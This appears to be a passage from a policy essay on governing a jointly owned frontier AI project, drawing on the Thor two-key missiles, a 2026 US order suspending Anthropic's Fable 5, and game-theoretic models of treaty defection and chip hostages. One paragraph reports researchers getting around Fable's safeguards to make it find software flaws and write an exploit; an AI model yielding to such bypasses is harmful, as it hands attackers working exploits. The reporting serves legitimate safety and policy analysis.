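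Delay helps the owners of an AI model less than the owner of a bomb. If a government seizes a locked bomb, the bomb is still in one place, and the owner can surround it, destroy it or negotiate for it while the government works on the lock. The owners of an encrypted weights file have these options only until someone decrypts it. After that, it may be copied to many places within hours.

Another difference is that in NATO, the country that feared theft designed the lock, and the host could not easily study it. In MacAskill's project, the host's own companies would make most of the chips that the other eight governments would rely on.

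### Two keys in Britain

When Britain hosted American Thor missiles, it wanted a veto too. In February 1958 the two governments agreed to station 60 of the missiles in eastern England, each with a 1.44-megaton warhead. The first arrived that September, according to Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history AF delivers first Thor IRBM*. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how the two governments divided control. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government over American nuclear operations in Britain, so ministers asked for wording "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". Under the resulting two-key system, Royal Air Force (RAF) crews ran the missiles and an American officer had custody of each warhead. The British key started the launch and the American key armed the warhead. Orders came through separate British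 and American chains of command.

Under the first plan, the warheads would have stayed in storage until a crisis. Making the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours if the Americans stored the warheads at Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk, or 24 hours if they stored them at the main missile bases. British intelligence then reported that Britain might get only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack. In May 1960 the governments decided to fit the warheads permanently, which made the missiles ready in 15 minutes.

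That decision gave up the strongest protection in the arrangement. An American official warned Secretary of State Christian Herter that with the warhead on the missile, "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". The official added that, by that reasoning, Britain could equally claim exclusive custody, since it also held a key.

Founders who kept their model encrypted between uses would come under the same pressure, because getting key shares from six governments would take too long in an emergency. Somebody will propose leaving the weights loaded, and the proposal will seem sensible when the danger is high.

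The keys were less reliable than the agreement implied. In 1960 an RAF launch officer leaned on the American keyway and accidentally armed a missile. The US Air Force and the manufacturer fixed the fault in every Thor. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two-key system was "a game we all played", apparently to improve it. Twigge and Scott write that the problems with accidental launch seem to have gone by the time of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

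The Americans never installed PALs on the Thors. Twigge and Scott think it perhaps not impossible that British crews could have armed the missiles in a crisis, though they found no sign that any crew considered it. They think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch. Actual control depended on which side had more people at the missile, regardless of the agreement's terms.

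The same would be true in Virginia. One Canadian engineer in a data centre with 200 American staff could report a break-in but not prevent it. Reporting may still be the most valuable job in the building, because a prompt report lets the other founders stop signing.

Britain's last Thor missiles left service in August 1963. Their record is encouraging about ordinary accidents but provides almost no evidence about defection, because the British and American governments wanted the same thing from the missiles throughout and were both worried about the Soviet Union.

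### Eighteen days in June

No government tested the Thor keys by trying to break them. The American government cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, without needing to break anything. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026 and given Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It forbade access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day.

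Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before exporting or re-exporting the models or transferring them within a foreign country, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay says such a letter lets the department tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a license. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a list of countries that includes Russia and China, but applied it to all foreign nationals. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

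The legal basis looks weak. Export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but a Fable user sees only the answers, not the weights. Regulators had earlier classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is probably that distillation makes access nearly as good as having the model, although the essay notes that the mere possibility of laborious extraction does not normally count as a release. A company sued on 23 June. Members of the House called the action an apparently "significant new application of export control authorities" in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026).

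None of this slowed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

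Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the surprisingly small cause. Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to have its own technical staff work with the government's testers.

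A similar letter to a joint project would stop the model. The order also covered foreign staff, so the Canadian and Japanese engineers who watched the machines in Virginia would lose access the same afternoon. It covered re-exports and transfers inside foreign countries too, so American officials could claim authority over copies of the model already in Ottawa or Tokyo, but they would have no police there to enforce the claim. If the other founders had the encrypted file, enough key shares and chips that accepted their own signatures, they could carry on without the United States. An American veto in the lock, which the United States would probably demand, would prevent this.

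A legal order cannot make a company hand over key shares it does not have. Each of the eight governments would hold its own share, so a letter from Lutnick could not obtain Germany's. An order to a chip maker would be more worrying because the chip maker's signing keys can open an enclave, as the launch sequence showed. Fable's customers knew within hours that something had happened because the model had disappeared, but a chip company could secretly certify one false chip without anyone losing access, so it could go unnoticed.

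Using such powers can drive allies away. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the order showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight and fuelled the push for national AI. It mentions a British industry coalition that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. A host that used its legal powers against a joint project might gain control of the model but lose the partners who would have paid for the next one.

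### When defection pays

Aarne and Petrie put this temptation into a small mathematical model. It has two players, who could be states or blocs, and each either keeps to an agreement on AI or secretly breaks it. If one side detects a violation, it abandons the agreement too and both race to build the most powerful AI. The model uses four quantities:

- U(C) is the value of continued cooperation, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1.
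- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, measured against cooperation. If U(W) is 2, a government values winning twice as much as the existing agreement.
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a disaster for both sides, such as war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a government wins the race if it was the first to defect. Quick detection keeps this close to 50%, and slow detection raises it.

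Losing the race and suffering a disaster are both valued at 0, so a government that defects first can expect a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D). Here U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the probability of disaster, and P(W|D) is the probability of winning after defecting. Cooperation holds as long as this payoff is below 1, the value of cooperating.

In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement, and the chance of disaster is 10%. The agreement holds unless a government thinks defecting first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning (1 / (1.5 × 0.9)), or odds of about three to one. They find it plausible that inspections would catch a violation early enough to make such odds very unlikely.

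The result depends heavily on the size of the prize. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise between governments that mostly want to keep what they have and governments that value each additional unit of territory and resources equally. They put the prize between 2 and 10 for the second kind. If it is 3 and the risk of disaster stays at 10%, a government with no head start can expect 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35 from defecting. That is more than 1, so defecting is the better choice even if the partners notice immediately. Cooperation becomes better only if the risk of disaster exceeds one in three.

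Aarne and Petrie also state that cooperation is safe, however large the first defector's lead, if P(doom) > 1/U(W), but their own formula leads to a different condition. If the defector is certain to win the race whenever disaster is avoided, cooperation requires U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). The two conditions agree only when the prize, U(W), is exactly 2. For a prize of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, so the printed version is too strict. For a prize of 3, the correct threshold is 67%, not 33%, so the printed version could make a dangerous agreement look safe. At a 40% risk of disaster, for example, a certain winner could expect 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, which is above the limit of 1.

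The error does not affect the 74% figure. They later write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still want to join a treaty for plausible values, but in their main example it wouldn't, because 1.35 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is greater than 1. It would join if the risk of disaster were above about 17%, or if the weaker state offered concessions that made cooperation more valuable, as Aarne and Petrie suggest.

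Nine founders with unequal shares are harder to fit into a two-player model, but the shares in MacAskill's plan give a rough idea of the temptation to defect. If each government values the project in proportion to its equity and could capture all of it by winning, then winning would be worth 1.92 times its share to the United States, which has 52%. With a 10% risk of disaster, the United States would defect if it thought its chance of winning was above 58%. It might well think so, since it would host half the project's chips and most of the leading AI companies. Each of the other eight founders, with about 1.9%, would gain 53 times its share by winning, so a 2% chance would be enough to tempt it. These estimates are crude because governments also care about treaties and allies, but they suggest that a small share gives a founder little reason to be loyal.

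A government might also defect out of suspicion, only to avoid being left behind. In the main example, whoever defects first has a 70% chance of victory. Staying loyal is worth 1 if the partner is loyal too and 0.405 if the partner has already defected. Defecting is worth 0.945 against a loyal partner and an expected 0.675 if both defect at the same time with equal chances. On these figures, a government does better by defecting once it believes there is more than about a 17% chance that its partner is secretly doing so. The agreement is fragile even though it meets the formula's condition. Evidence that the partner is behaving well is therefore valuable.

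Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications. The most important is ignoring that a country might much prefer losing to a rival government over losing control to AI. If a government valued losing to a rival at 0.2 instead of 0, the limit in the main example would fall from 74% to 70%. A real defection could also be partial, such as refusing one inspection or researching how to open a chip. The partners would then have to decide whether that was enough to end the agreement.

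### Inspection or enforced rules

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under verification alone, chips can report what they are doing but will run anything, and the parties rely on threats to punish violations. Under enforced rules, the chips will not run forbidden work. Their model gives a reason to doubt that enforcement is safer.

With verification, a government that cheats gets a small lead, because the others' chips can run anything and they can respond as soon as they detect the cheating. P(W|D) therefore stays near 50%. With enforced rules, P(W|D) could be much higher, because a government that got around the restrictions could run anything while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Physical tampering takes labour and would probably spread slowly, but a software flaw might unlock a great many chips at once. Aarne and Petrie think that fear of this might deter states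 from signing.

If a defector under verification has a 55% chance of winning, the prize is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 20%, defection is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.66. The risk is higher than before because all the unrestricted chips could be turned to a race overnight. If a secret way around the enforced rules gave a 90% chance of winning and the risk were 10%, defection would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215. Verification looks more stable, and the greater danger of a race helps because it deters both sides.

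But the second calculation applies only after a government has found the flaw. If it has a one in twenty chance of ever finding one, then in the other nineteen cases enforced rules leave it few means of defecting, whereas under verification it can defect at any time. Frightened governments also don't always act as the formula recommends. Under verification, a false alarm could bring all the unrestricted chips into a race that neither side wanted, which Aarne and Petrie describe as sudden unraveling.

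Enforced rules have a further advantage for the founders' finished model, because inspectors would discover a copied weights file too late. The founders would do well to enforce the rules on access to the weights and verify compliance with the rest. They would also do well to keep some ability to lift the rules quickly on their own chips if a partner has got around them.

Aarne and Petrie also consider how an agreement might survive a violation. If the violator has gained only a small lead, the other governments could let it return in exchange for a period of more intrusive inspections. This is reasonable for a secret data centre, although there may be others that have not been found. It would not work for copied weights, because inspectors cannot prove that a government has deleted them.

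### Chips as hostages

Another approach is to reduce the gains from defection. The fallback in MacAskill's plan does this by giving each founder ownership of a fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy them. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, suggested this arrangement as one the United States might accept more readily than kill switches.

One government could then damage the project but not end it. With nine equal owners, a founder that destroyed its chips would leave the other eight with 89% of the computing power. If the United States seized the project, its eight partners could together leave it with only its own ninth. Half of the project's chips would be in the United States, so if each founder's chips were split evenly between the two halves, only about 5.6% of all the chips would be both owned by the United States and located there.

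Dividing the chips in proportion to equity would be a much weaker deterrent. The eight smaller founders hold 15 of the founders' 67 percentage points, so they could destroy only about 22% of the chips. The United States would keep the other 78%, half of them at home, and could probably tolerate the loss. It would presumably prefer this division for that reason, and the smaller founders would have to bargain for more chips than their equity would give them.

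Each founder also needs to own chips in the host state's buildings. If Japan owned only chips in Japan, destroying them would do little to a host that had taken over the site in Virginia. The host must not be able to reach a founder's chips before that founder can destroy them. As with kill switches, the host could block the command, so the chips would have to destroy themselves unless a fresh signature arrived from their owner. A storm that broke the connection for long enough would therefore destroy them too.

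A milder first step would reduce that risk. Chips that missed a renewal could lock for a month and self-destruct only if somebody opened the enclosure or the month passed without a signature. A threat to lock the chips would also be more credible than a threat to destroy them. If the project had a million chips at $30,000 each, one founder's equal share would be worth $3.3 billion, and the host would know that a minister who had only a suspicion would hesitate to destroy it.

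In Aarne and Petrie's formula, the hostages work by lowering the defector's chance of winning. Suppose a host that keeps all the chips has an 80% chance, which makes defecting worth 1.08 in their main example. If losing the partners' chips cut that chance to 50%, defecting would be worth 0.675 and the host would do better to stay. For this to work, the project must hold a large share of the world's best chips. If American companies had just as many in their own data centres, the government could use those instead.

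The threat to destroy the chips also protects future models more than the current one. A host that lost most of the chips would take longer to train a successor and could run fewer copies of the current model. But it could still run a stolen copy on 13 H100s, and destroying hundreds of thousands of chips would not undo the theft.
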